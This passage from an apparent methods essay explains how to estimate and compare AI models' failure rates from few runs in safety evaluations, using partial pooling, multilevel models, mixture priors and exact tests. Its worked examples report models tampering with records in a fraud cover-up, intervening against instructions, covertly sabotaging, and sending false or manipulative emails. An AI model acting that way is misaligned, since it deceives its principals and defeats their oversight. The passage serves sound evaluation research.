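The observed shares vary for two reasons. The models have different failure rates, and chance moves each share away from its model's rate. In the beta-binomial model, the weight on the group average is exactly the fraction of the variance that comes from chance:

(*a* + *b*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*) = variance from chance/total variance of the observed shares

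That fraction is about 4% for record tampering and 18% for unauthorised intervention. For the baseball players, Efron and Morris estimated the corresponding weight at 79%. The spread of the results provides an estimate of how closely AI models resemble one another, so an analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether they are as similar as baseball players.

By the same algebra, if the failure rates follow the fitted distribution, pooling reduces the average squared error as much as *a* + *b* extra runs of every model would. In the intervention scenario, that is about 4.4 runs per model, which would cost $4 to $7 with standard Petri audits and roughly $80 to $150 with more realistic ones. The gain is modest with 20 runs per model, but with five runs pooling would nearly double the information.

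Pooling also adjusts to unequal numbers of runs. With the intervention fit, a model with no failures would get an estimated failure rate of 19% after 5 runs, 7.5% after 20, and 1.7% after 100.

Shrinkage can change the order of the estimates. Efron and Morris analysed tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, on 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate had 29% more infections than expected for its residents' ages, but this figure was very imprecise, and shrinkage reduced it to 3.5%. The next city had 21% more than expected, with a much smaller standard error, so its estimate fell only to 19%, well above the first city's.

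A dozen models give only a rough estimate of *a* + *b*, however. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate from the intervention data would be 11 instead of 4.4, and the estimate for Opus 4.7 would rise from 16% to 20%. The simple fit treats *a* and *b* as known, so its credible intervals are somewhat too narrow. A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on *a* and *b* and averages over their plausible values. This takes more computing, but each model's interval then reflects the uncertainty about *a* and *b*.

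### Adding developers and scenarios

The beta-binomial model treats the tested models as one undivided group. An evaluator usually knows more than that, for example which models come from the same developer and which results come from the same scenario. A multilevel logistic model can use this information. For model *m* from developer *d* in scenario *s*, it assumes

failures ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*)

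ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + developer_*d* + model_*m* + scenario_*s* + interaction_*ms*

The left side of the last line is the log-odds of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% failure rate, −2.9 means about 5% and 2.9 means about 95%. Any value of the sum on the right corresponds to a rate between 0% and 100%. The term α is the overall level. Each of the other terms comes from a bell curve centred on zero, with its own standard deviation, which is estimated from the data. These standard deviations control the amount of shrinkage, as *a* + *b* does in the beta-binomial model, and a small standard deviation means strong shrinkage.

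The developer term allows models from one company to resemble each other more than models from different companies. Fitting the beta-binomial model to the record-tampering counts of the five Claude models alone shows its likely effect. These models average 14%, and *a* + *b* is about 5.3. The estimate for Sonnet 4.6 then rises from 1.7% to 2.9%, even though the Claude average is far below the 46% for all 13 models, because the Claude models are more alike than the whole group and the pull toward their average is therefore stronger. The multilevel model's estimate would fall somewhere between these two, depending on how much developers differ.

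The model term covers how a model differs from its developer's other models across all scenarios. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each have one model in the data, so their counts can show only the sum of the model and developer terms, not each term separately.

The scenario term raises or lowers the log-odds of failure for every model. A scenario in which nearly all models often fail gets a high value, so a failure there is weaker evidence that a particular model is unusually prone to fail. Estimating how much scenarios vary requires many more than two scenarios.

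The interaction term accounts for a model doing unusually well or badly in a particular scenario. The two scenarios in the table show why it is needed. Among the 12 models tested in both, the correlation between the observed rates is −0.14, so a model's result in one scenario barely helps predict its result in the other. Grok 4.3 tampered with records in 19 runs and intervened in 3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered in 6 and intervened in 19. This isn't very surprising, because tampering means obeying a harmful request and intervening means disobeying an instruction.

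The interaction term lets the statistical model attribute most of the differences to the interaction and keep the tampering and intervention results nearly separate. Without the term, it would use every tampering count as evidence about intervention. Each AI model has to face each scenario more than once, because an interaction would otherwise look the same as chance.

### What the model does with a count of zero

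Without pooling, ordinary logistic regression can't give a useful estimate for a model with no observed failures. The best-fitting failure rate is zero, which corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity, so the software either reports an error or returns a meaningless large number with an enormous standard error.

In a multilevel model, the bell curve rules this out. Suppose the only term that varies is the model term, α is 0, and the standard deviation between models is σ. After 20 clean runs, the most plausible log-odds η maximise the log of the likelihood plus the log of the prior density:

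20 · ln(1 − *p*) − η²/(2σ²)

The expression reaches its maximum where 20*p* = −η/σ². The left side is the expected number of failures in 20 runs. As η falls further below the group, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. With σ = 3, which allows models to differ widely, the solution is η = −3.8, or a failure rate of 2.1%. With σ = 1, it is η = −2.1, or 10.6%.

So a model with no observed failures can get estimates that differ by a factor of five, depending on σ, which measures how much the models differ. When σ must be estimated from the data, the estimate depends on the other models' failure counts. It also depends on the prior on σ, especially when there are few models.

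### From log-odds to a generalised rate

A multilevel model can also estimate the generalised rate, but converting the average log-odds directly gives the wrong figure. Suppose a model's log-odds of failure vary between scenarios with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 2. Converting the average gives a failure rate of 4.7%, which is the rate in a typical scenario. The average failure rate over all scenarios is about 13%, because a few scenarios with very high rates raise it. An evaluator should therefore simulate many scenarios from the fitted model, convert each one's log-odds to a failure rate and average the rates.

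### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software package for such models. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, intended it partly for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The package estimates all the terms and standard deviations together by drawing thousands of random samples from their joint distribution, given the data and the priors. It can also compare alternative statistical models by estimating how well each would predict new data.

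In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores an estimated 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the multilevel estimate of overall performance lies halfway between the two subject scores. The simple average weights every question equally and the multilevel estimate weights both subjects equally, so it would be fairer to say that they measure different things than to say, as Luettgau and colleagues do, that the simple average overestimates performance.

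Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Conventional tests and the multilevel model find differences on the same two benchmarks, one about data-science code and one about reading comprehension. The benchmarks have between 257 and 3,498 questions each, so pooling had little uncertainty to reduce.

The example closest to a test with few long trials uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents that can use tools. The data contain 11,650 attempts by four models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, models either always passed or always failed. Even with a separate effect for each task, a binomial model fit worse than a beta-binomial version, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend for agent tests. In the fitted model, more reasoning effort appeared to help o3-mini at every difficulty level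 and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

These examples use real benchmarks whose true success rates are unknown, so they show how the methods' answers differ but not which are closer to the truth. The paper also says that such models need no correction for multiple comparisons, but this depends on whether the assumed group is appropriate.

Evaluators should check the priors before copying them. The prior in the comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gives about a 95% probability that the standard deviation between models is below 0.2 in log-odds, or roughly 5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. Data from thousands of questions can override such a prior, but data from 20 runs per model may not. Using it on the record-tampering counts would raise the estimate for Sonnet 4.6 to well above 10%. The GAIA example uses a prior that allows several times more variation between models.

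*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) used the package to compare simple confidence intervals, the ordinary bootstrap, the cluster bootstrap and multilevel Bayesian models. It compared them on question-and-answer benchmarks and an agent benchmark, and on the agent benchmark it also tested how the methods perform with less data.

The methods that ignored grouping gave biased estimates, which could lead researchers to find differences between models that don't exist. The cluster bootstrap accounted for grouping, but its estimates varied substantially with the amount of data. The multilevel models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

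Stability is useful when an evaluator can do only a few runs, but a stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate. An estimate that depends mostly on its prior will be stable even if the prior is wrong.

### NIST's analysis of 22 models

Keller and colleagues compared simple averages with generalised linear mixed models, a family that includes the multilevel logistic model above. They used simulated data and real results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

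The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. A simple average with one attempt per question gave the widest, and averages over repeated attempts fell in between. The estimates were similar. According to NIST's summary, the mixed model also produced similar estimates and used the data more efficiently on simulated benchmarks, provided that its assumptions suited the data.

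Analysing all the models together provides the extra precision. When 22 models answer the same question, their answers show how difficult it is, so the analysis can separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A regression on one model's answers would have much less information about each question.

The difficulty estimates can also expose problems with a test. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or some labels are wrong. An evaluator of harmful behaviour could similarly use scenario estimates to find, for example, a scenario in which every model fails because the instructions are unclear.

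The gain may not carry over fully to such evaluations. In knowledge tests, a question that is hard for one model is often hard for others. The correlation of −0.14 between record tampering and intervention suggests that safety scenarios can rank models very differently, and when they do, other models' results help less. Mixed models also need assumptions about how abilities and difficulties are distributed. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but checks on two scenarios or six developers would have little statistical power.

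### When the groups are unknown

Fitting a multilevel model requires knowing which trials belong together. In a small study, scenario names identify the groups, but a large test may contain many unlabeled near-copies of the same prompt. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) developed a method that finds the groups from the text of the prompts.

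The method converts each prompt to a vector that represents its meaning and groups prompts whose vectors point in similar directions. All prompts in a group share one success rate, with a uniform prior. If a group contains *r* prompts, each tried *m* times, and *x* of the attempts succeed, the group's rate has the posterior Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *rm* − *x*). The overall rate is the average of the group rates, so ten near-copies together count no more than one prompt unlike all the others.

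The number of groups is unknown, so the method draws many possible numbers from a prior. For each number, it divides the prompts into that many groups, draws a rate for each group and calculates how well the grouping explains the results. Groupings that explain the results better get more weight in the final estimate.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. They ran every prompt 25 times on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. The new method reduced the average error in predicting results for held-out prompts by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignore groups. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

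Grouping near-copies can change a comparison between models. On prompts that try to make a model print hidden terminal control codes, the simple success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. After grouping, the rates were 25% or 26% for Mamba, depending on how the method represented the text, and 24% for Pythia. Most of the apparent difference came from the number of near-copies in each group.

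The intervals are less trustworthy than the estimates. When people defined the groups for the same attack, Mamba's rate was 20%, outside both of the method's intervals (24% to 28% and 25% to 26%). Those intervals account for uncertainty about the number of groups and the rate in each group found, but not for the possibility that a new set of prompts would contain other groups. They are therefore closer to intervals for the fixed-scenario rate than for the generalised rate.

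Scenarios with similar wording also don't always produce similar behaviour. Two cover-up scenarios may be nearly identical except that a lawyer has warned the model in one of them, and that one sentence could change the failure rate. Llewellyn and colleagues tested only single prompts. For conversations with several turns, which they leave to future work, they suggest combining the representations of all the turns. But in a Petri audit, the auditor writes those turns differently in every run, so a method that groups runs by their text might separate runs of the same scenario.

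## When does pooling across models mislead?

Partial pooling treats the models' failure rates as draws from one group. This is reasonable if the models are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to think one model more likely to fail than another. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* defines two quantities as exchangeable if swapping them in any statement leaves its probability unchanged. An evaluator who already expects Grok 4.3 to fail more often than Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't consider them exchangeable.

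Models can have very different failure rates and still be exchangeable, as long as the evaluator can't predict which ones will fail more often. Evaluators who know different things can therefore disagree about whether the same models are exchangeable. For example, Lynch and colleagues developed their scenario about removing a model's introspection mainly by testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who knew this had a reason to treat those two differently from the other models before the 240 runs began.

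### Ten models with no covert sabotage

In that scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its intervention in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20. The other ten models committed no such covert sabotage in a combined 200 runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 15% for each of these ten models taken separately, but only 1.5% when their runs are pooled.

The 1.5% limit holds for the average of the ten rates if the runs are independent and the evaluator chose the ten models in advance. For an average rate p̄, the chance of 200 clean runs is at most (1 − p̄)^200, whether or not the ten rates are equal. But one model's rate can be dangerously far above the average. If nine models never sabotage and the tenth does so 13.9% of the time, the average is 1.4%, and all 200 runs will still be clean 5% of the time. The 1.5% limit applies to each model only if all ten have nearly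 the same rate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 failures are evidence against a shared failure rate. If all 12 models had the overall rate of 12 in 240, or 5%, a given model would have about a one in two billion chance of 11 or more failures. Even models from the same developer can therefore differ widely in this scenario, since Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no covert sabotage. The data don't rule out smaller differences among the ten models with no failures.

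The ten models were also grouped only because they had no failures. Suppose 12 models all have a failure rate of 5%. On average, about four of them will complete 20 runs without failing. If an evaluator pools only those models, the 95% upper limit will be below the true rate in 86% of such experiments.

### What AI models have in common

Models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, and some are derived from the same earlier model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same architecture.

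Models from different developers can still be related. In a smaller set of 71 models, one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. If two of ten models that showed no failures are near-copies, the ten provide evidence about fewer than ten separate systems.

How much the developer matters also depends on the behaviour. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had 13 models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They measured the share of each model's emails that contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Among models from the same developer, these rates had an average standard deviation of 10.0 points. The developers' averages had a standard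 deviation of only 2.2 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 points if developers made no difference. Some of the variation within developers is noise, because one model sent only 21 emails and another sent 469.

Record tampering in the fraud cover-up scenario appears to vary by developer. The average rate is 14% for the Claude models, 32% for the Gemini models and 75% for the GPT models. These averages have a standard deviation of 31 points, compared with about 13 if developers made no difference. Grouping models by developer would therefore help estimate rates of tampering, but not of dishonest emails.

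Pooling can also mislead when the models' good results all depend on the test conditions. In *History Anchors* (2026), four models from Anthropic and OpenAI took no unsafe action in 100 scenarios each. Pooling them gives 0 in 400 and an upper limit of 0.75% on the rate of unsafe actions. When the researchers added one sentence asking the models to stay consistent with earlier behaviour, which had been harmful, all four chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time. Pooling more models under the original conditions would have lowered the limit without revealing the effect of that sentence.

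### How a group can hide a dangerous model

Fitting one beta distribution to all 12 counts of covert sabotage gives an *a* + *b* of about 1, so the group adds roughly as much weight to each model's estimate as one extra run would. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro falls only from 55% to 53%. Pooling changes the estimate so little because Gemini 3.1 Pro's own result makes the models look very different from one another.

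The pull can be much stronger when the group distribution comes from other models. Suppose an evaluator had tested the other 11 models first. Those models sabotaged one run in 220, and their counts vary almost exactly as much as chance predicts, so the same fit gives an *a* + *b* of about 4,200. If the evaluator then used this distribution as the prior for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its 11 failures in 20 runs would give an estimated failure rate of 0.7%.

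A bell curve on the log-odds scale has the same weakness. If it is centred on −3, or about 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the most plausible rate for a model with 11 failures in 20 trials is 21%, because the curve's thin tails make a rate near 55% almost impossible. Student's *t* distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, gives 47% with the same centre and scale and four degrees of freedom. The heavier tails barely change the estimate for a model with no failures in 20 trials, which is 3.9% with the bell curve and 4.0% with the *t* distribution.

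Another remedy comes from basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer. A drug that fails against most types may still work well against one, and pooling could hide this. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) describes the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, which gives each cancer type some probability of not belonging to the group. For AI models, with θ*ᵢ* as the log-odds of failure for model *i*, it would be

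θ*ᵢ* ~ Normal(μ₀, σ₀²) with probability π*ᵢ*

θ*ᵢ* ~ Normal(μ*ᵢ*, σ*ᵢ*²) with probability 1 − π*ᵢ*

The top line describes the common group, whose centre and spread come from the data. The bottom line treats the model on its own, with a separate prior that the analyst sets. Bayes' rule then updates π*ᵢ* according to how well each line explains the model's count.

In a simplified version with beta distributions, each model has a 90% chance of belonging to the group fitted without Gemini 3.1 Pro and a 10% chance of being separate from it, with a uniform prior on its failure rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 failures in 20 trials are practically impossible under the group distribution, but the uniform prior gives every count from 0 to 20 a probability of 1 in 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore almost certainly separate from the group, and its estimated failure rate is (11 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 55%.

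| Model | Covert sabotage in 20 runs | One beta, all 12 models | One beta, fitted without Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same beta, with a 10% chance of standing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 53% | 0.7% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Each of the other ten | 0 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When a model has few failures, its estimate depends on the chosen probability that it stands alone. Setting that probability to 50% raises the estimate for Kimi K2.6 from 1.0% to 3.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stays at 55%. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) notes that the choice of weights can change the amount of borrowing and may require expert judgement. A mixture also can't identify a dangerous model that happened not to fail. A model with a 10% failure rate has a 12% chance of no failures in 20 runs, and its estimate would then be 0.5%.

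### Using what is known about the models

If an evaluator knows something that distinguishes the AI models, the statistical model can include it. For example, AI models may be exchangeable within each developer but not across developers. Bernardo (1996) calls this kind of structure partial exchangeability in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, and the developer term in a multilevel model represents it. Predictors such as an AI model's size or generation can account for further differences, so that only the remaining differences have to be exchangeable.

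Choosing the predictors can be difficult. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four larger models each cooperated 69% to 72% of the time. But cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash.

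A developer average would be a poor forecast for the next OpenAI or Google model. A single generation effect for all developers would also forecast poorly, because the OpenAI and Google trends run in opposite directions and would largely cancel out. Each developer would need its own trend, and a dozen models from six developers are too few to estimate those trends.

The best predictor of a model's behavior may also depend on which aspect of that behavior is being measured. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) found that a model's generation predicts whether it holds its position under pressure, while the company that built it predicts how it does so.

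### When a dozen models can't settle the spread

The 11 models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro had only one failure among them, which is almost no evidence about whether failures cluster in particular models. Their counts are about half as likely with an *a* + *b* of 5 as with 4,200, which is weak evidence against the smaller value. But for a new model with 11 failures in 20 runs, the estimated failure rate is 44% with the smaller value and 0.7% with the larger.

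*Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects for patient-centered outcomes research* warns that the prior on the spread between groups often matters when there are few groups or the groups barely differ. But in its medical example, changing the scale of one such prior from 0.1 to 100 had very little effect. An analyst has to try several priors to find out whether the choice matters.

A more systematic approach is to analyse the data under a whole set of priors and report the range of answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with 3 heads in 10 coin flips. Instead of one Beta(α, β) prior, they allow every combination of α and β between 1 and 3. The estimate is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β), which ranges from 29% to 43%. (The paper prints a narrower range,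 31% to 38%.)

Their method, HIP-LLM, applies this to one model's results on several types of task, but the same mathematics would work for several models in one scenario. The success rates come from a beta distribution with average μ and pooling strength ν, which corresponds to *a* + *b* above:

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), with μ ~ Beta(*a*, *b*) and ν ~ Gamma(*c*, *d*)

Here *a* and *b* describe beliefs about the average, and *c* and *d* describe beliefs about the pooling strength. The analyst gives a range for each of the four. In the main experiments, *c* and *d* each run from 1 to 25, so the expected pooling strength, *c*/*d*, runs from 0.04 to 25 extra trials.

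The resulting range shows only how much the best estimate changes with the prior. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6%, the best estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% with smaller samples and from 57.8% to 58.0% with samples ten times as large. Both ranges missed the true rate because they don't account for chance variation in the data.

*More Agents, More Reliable* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies HIP-LLM to three AI agents that read hazard warnings for chemicals. On substances with a single warning, the agents had no failures in 20, 18 and 20 runs, but the upper ends of their estimated failure rates were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%. These differed mainly because of the agents' results on substances with several warnings, where they failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs.

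That borrowing is reasonable if the two kinds of substance require similar skills, but the analysis also counted repeated runs on only nine substances as independent, and using a wide set of priors doesn't correct for that. When the team counted each substance once, the upper end of the estimate for the best agent's overall failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

### The fairness objection

With a single beta distribution, the estimate for Kimi K2.6 is 5.0% when the fit includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% when it doesn't. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, could reasonably object that a competitor's behaviour had raised its score tenfold. Grouping models by developer would still give Gemini 3.5 Flash a higher estimate than DeepSeek V4, although neither showed any covert sabotage, because Gemini 3.5 Flash shares a developer with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

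Defenders of pooling usually reply that it lowers the total error, and that raw scores are unfair too because they depend partly on luck. Hospital rankings raise the same issue. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in Germany, notes that shrunken death rates predict hospitals' future performance better than conventional estimates do. Shrinking the rates also makes a small hospital less likely to get a bad rating after a few unlucky deaths.

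Pooling can reduce the total squared error across models, which is a good reason to use it when the goal is accurate estimates overall. The argument is weaker for a decision about one model, because a lower total error doesn't guarantee a lower error for that model. Squared error also treats underestimates and overestimates of the same size as equally bad, but missing a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

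Austin (2008), in *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling*, derived rules for classifying hospitals under several ways of costing mistakes. In the simplest case, suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs *C* times as much as holding back a safe one. If *q* is the probability that the model is dangerous, holding it back is cheaper on average when

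*q* > 1/(1 + *C*)

With *C* = 19, the evaluator should hold a model back if the probability that it is dangerous is above 5%. Suppose "dangerous" means a rate of covert sabotage above 10%. For a model with 20 clean runs, a uniform prior gives an 11% probability that it is dangerous, so the evaluator should hold it back and test it further. The beta distribution fitted to all 12 models gives about 0.2%, so the evaluator should release it. The model's own runs are the same in both cases, so the decision to release it depends on the other models' results. Unless there is good evidence that those models are comparable, it is safer to base the decision on the upper limit from the model's own runs.

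### Checking a pooled analysis

A posterior predictive check uses the fitted model to simulate new results and compares them with the real ones. Complete pooling clearly fails this check. If all 12 models had the same 5% rate of covert sabotage, about four would have no failures on average, but ten had none. The beta distribution fitted to all 12 models passes, because it predicts ten models with no failures on average, and about a third of the simulated groups contain a model with 11 or more failures. Other distributions might pass too, since one outlier is little evidence about the shape of the tail.

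Analysts can also compare statistical models by how well they predict data that weren't used to fit them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted versions with and without pooling across five laboratory tasks. It then used leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well the remaining data predict each observation, to choose between versions that also accounted for each participant's skill, and selected the pooled one. To test how well the group predicts a new AI model, an evaluator should leave out all of that model's runs, because any that remain would provide information about its failure rate.

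Refitting without each model in turn takes little extra work and can reveal that the fit depends heavily on one model, even when the other checks miss it. Here, removing Gemini 3.1 Pro raises *a* + *b* from 1 to about 4,200, so no single value reliably describes how much the models differ. Printing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates helps readers spot such problems. For example, seeing 11 failures in 20 runs next to an estimate of 0.7% would give them reason to question the group distribution and read the transcripts.

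## How can one tell whether two models differ?

In the fraud cover-up scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with records in 8 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 of 20. If the two models had the same failure rate, a gap this large would arise by chance only 1% or 2% of the time. A reader comparing error bars might still conclude that the rates could well be equal, because the 95% Wilson intervals, 22% to 61% and 1% to 24%, overlap slightly.

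### Why overlapping intervals mislead

If two estimates each have a standard error of *s*, their 95% intervals extend 1.96*s* to either side and separate only when the estimates are more than 3.92*s* apart. A smaller gap can still be significant, because the two errors are independent and rarely both take extreme values in opposite directions. The standard error of the difference is √(*s*² + *s*²), or 1.41*s*, so a gap of 1.96 × 1.41*s* = 2.77*s* is significant at the 5% level.

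The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates are equal. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, as Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Two models can therefore be clearly different even if their intervals overlap a little.

Arawjo also notes that AI companies usually draw error bars of one standard error, which can lead readers to make the opposite mistake and take a gap between the bars as a significant difference. Two such bars stop overlapping once the estimates are 2*s* apart, where the p-value is still about 0.16.

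### An interval for the difference

It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Newcombe's method, from 1998, builds one from the two Wilson intervals. If model 1 has an observed failure rate of p̂₁ and a Wilson interval from *l*₁ to *u*₁, and model 2 has p̂₂, *l*₂ and *u*₂, the limits for the difference are

lower limit = p̂₁ − p̂₂ − √((p̂₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper limit = p̂₁ − p̂₂ + √((*u*₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − *l*₂)²)

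The lower limit combines the two errors that would make the true difference smaller than the observed one, an overestimate of model 1's rate and an underestimate of model 2's. For Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the observed difference is 35 percentage points and the interval runs from 9 to 57. This is fairly strong evidence that the rates differ, but it leaves the size of the difference largely uncertain.

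Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated the exact coverage of several such intervals. They advise against the textbook interval unless each group has at least 100 trials. They prefer Newcombe's interval when each group has more than 30 trials. For smaller samples they prefer a more complicated exact interval, especially when both rates are close to 0% or 100%, because Newcombe's interval performs well but its coverage can fall slightly below 95%.

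A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model's failure rate is higher than the other's. Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of pairs of rates from the two models' posterior distributions and count how often the first model's rate is higher. With uniform priors, there is a 99.6% probability that Opus 4.6 has a higher failure rate than Opus 4.8.

This probability is easy to overrate because it starts at 50% before any runs. If one model fails once in 20 runs and the other fails in none of its 20, it rises to 76%. It also doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter, so an evaluator should report the interval with it.

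### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test needs neither a prior nor a bell curve. Suppose one model has no failures in 20 runs and another has five. If the models have the same failure rate, the five failures are equally likely to fall on any five of the 40 runs. The probability that all five fall on the second model's runs is

C(20, 5)/C(40, 5) = 15,504/658,008 = 2.4%

The opposite result, with all five failures in the first model's runs, would be equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 0.047. With four failures against none, it is 0.106. A model therefore needs at least five failures in 20 runs to differ significantly from a model with none.

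The gap needed for significance grows as the lower failure count rises. A model needs at least seven failures to differ significantly from a model with one, at least nine to differ from a model with two, and at least ten to differ from a model with three. In the fraud cover-up data, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6 failures differ significantly from Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0 but not from Opus 4.8's 1 (p = 0.09). Opus 4.7's 3 failures don't differ significantly from Sonnet 4.6's 0 (p = 0.23). These are single comparisons, and anyone testing all 78 pairs of models would need to correct for multiple comparisons.

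### Barnard's alternative

Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than the stated 5%, but it also misses more real differences. It compares the data only with results that have the same total number of failures, and there are few of those. With 20 runs per model and five failures in total, the smallest possible p-value is 0.047 and the next is above 0.3. With the same number of runs, the test raises a false alarm in about 2% of experiments if both models fail half the time, and in 0.2% if both fail 5% of the time.

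Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with extremely cautious priors. In effect, these priors add one failure to the record of the model that looks safer and one clean run to the other's.

Barnard's test, from 1945, lets the total number of failures vary. It takes a possible common failure rate, such as 30%, and adds up the probabilities of all pairs of failure counts that differ at least as strongly as the observed pair. It repeats this for every common rate from 0% to 100% and reports the largest sum as the p-value, so the false-alarm rate still can't exceed 5%. For four failures against none, the p-value falls from 0.106 to 0.039.

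Fagerland and colleagues give the example of a trial of adrenaline doses for children in cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 children survived for a day on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, and an exact test of Barnard's type gives 0.028.

The table applies the methods to six pairs from the fraud cover-up data. The probabilities use uniform priors.

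| Models compared | Failures in 20 runs each | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Probability that the first model's rate is higher | Fisher p | Barnard p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 and 1 | 9 to 57 | 99.6% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 and 0 | 8 to 52 | 99.6% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 and 6 | 4 to 58 | 98.5% | 0.056 | 0.038 |
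| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 and 2 | 3 to 53 | 98.4% | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 and 0 | −4 to 36 | 94.7% | 0.23 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 and 8 | −5 to 50 | 93.9% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The third and fourth pairs are significant by Barnard's test but not by Fisher's. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the counts, since running both and reporting the smaller p-value amounts to always using the less conservative test. Barnard's test is the better default for 20 runs per model, and standard statistical software includes it.

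### When both models face the same scenarios

The methods so far treat the two sets of runs as unrelated. That is right for the fraud cover-up data, because one model's seventh run has no special connection to another model's seventh run. If both models face the same set of scenarios, however, the evaluator can compare them scenario by scenario. A hard scenario then raises both failure rates, and much of its effect cancels out of the difference. The general formula is

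Var(p̂₁ − p̂₂) = Var(p̂₁) + Var(p̂₂) − 2 · Cov(p̂₁, p̂₂)

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail in the same scenarios, and an unpaired analysis leaves it out.

The model in the earlier example fails 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and 50% in the other half. A second model fails 10 points more often in every scenario. An evaluator runs each model 20 times in each of five scenarios. If each model gets its own five scenarios, the standard error of the difference is 14.0 points. If both get the same five, it is 6.1 points, because only the randomness of the runs remains. This is the best case, since in practice the gap between two models also varies from scenario to scenario.

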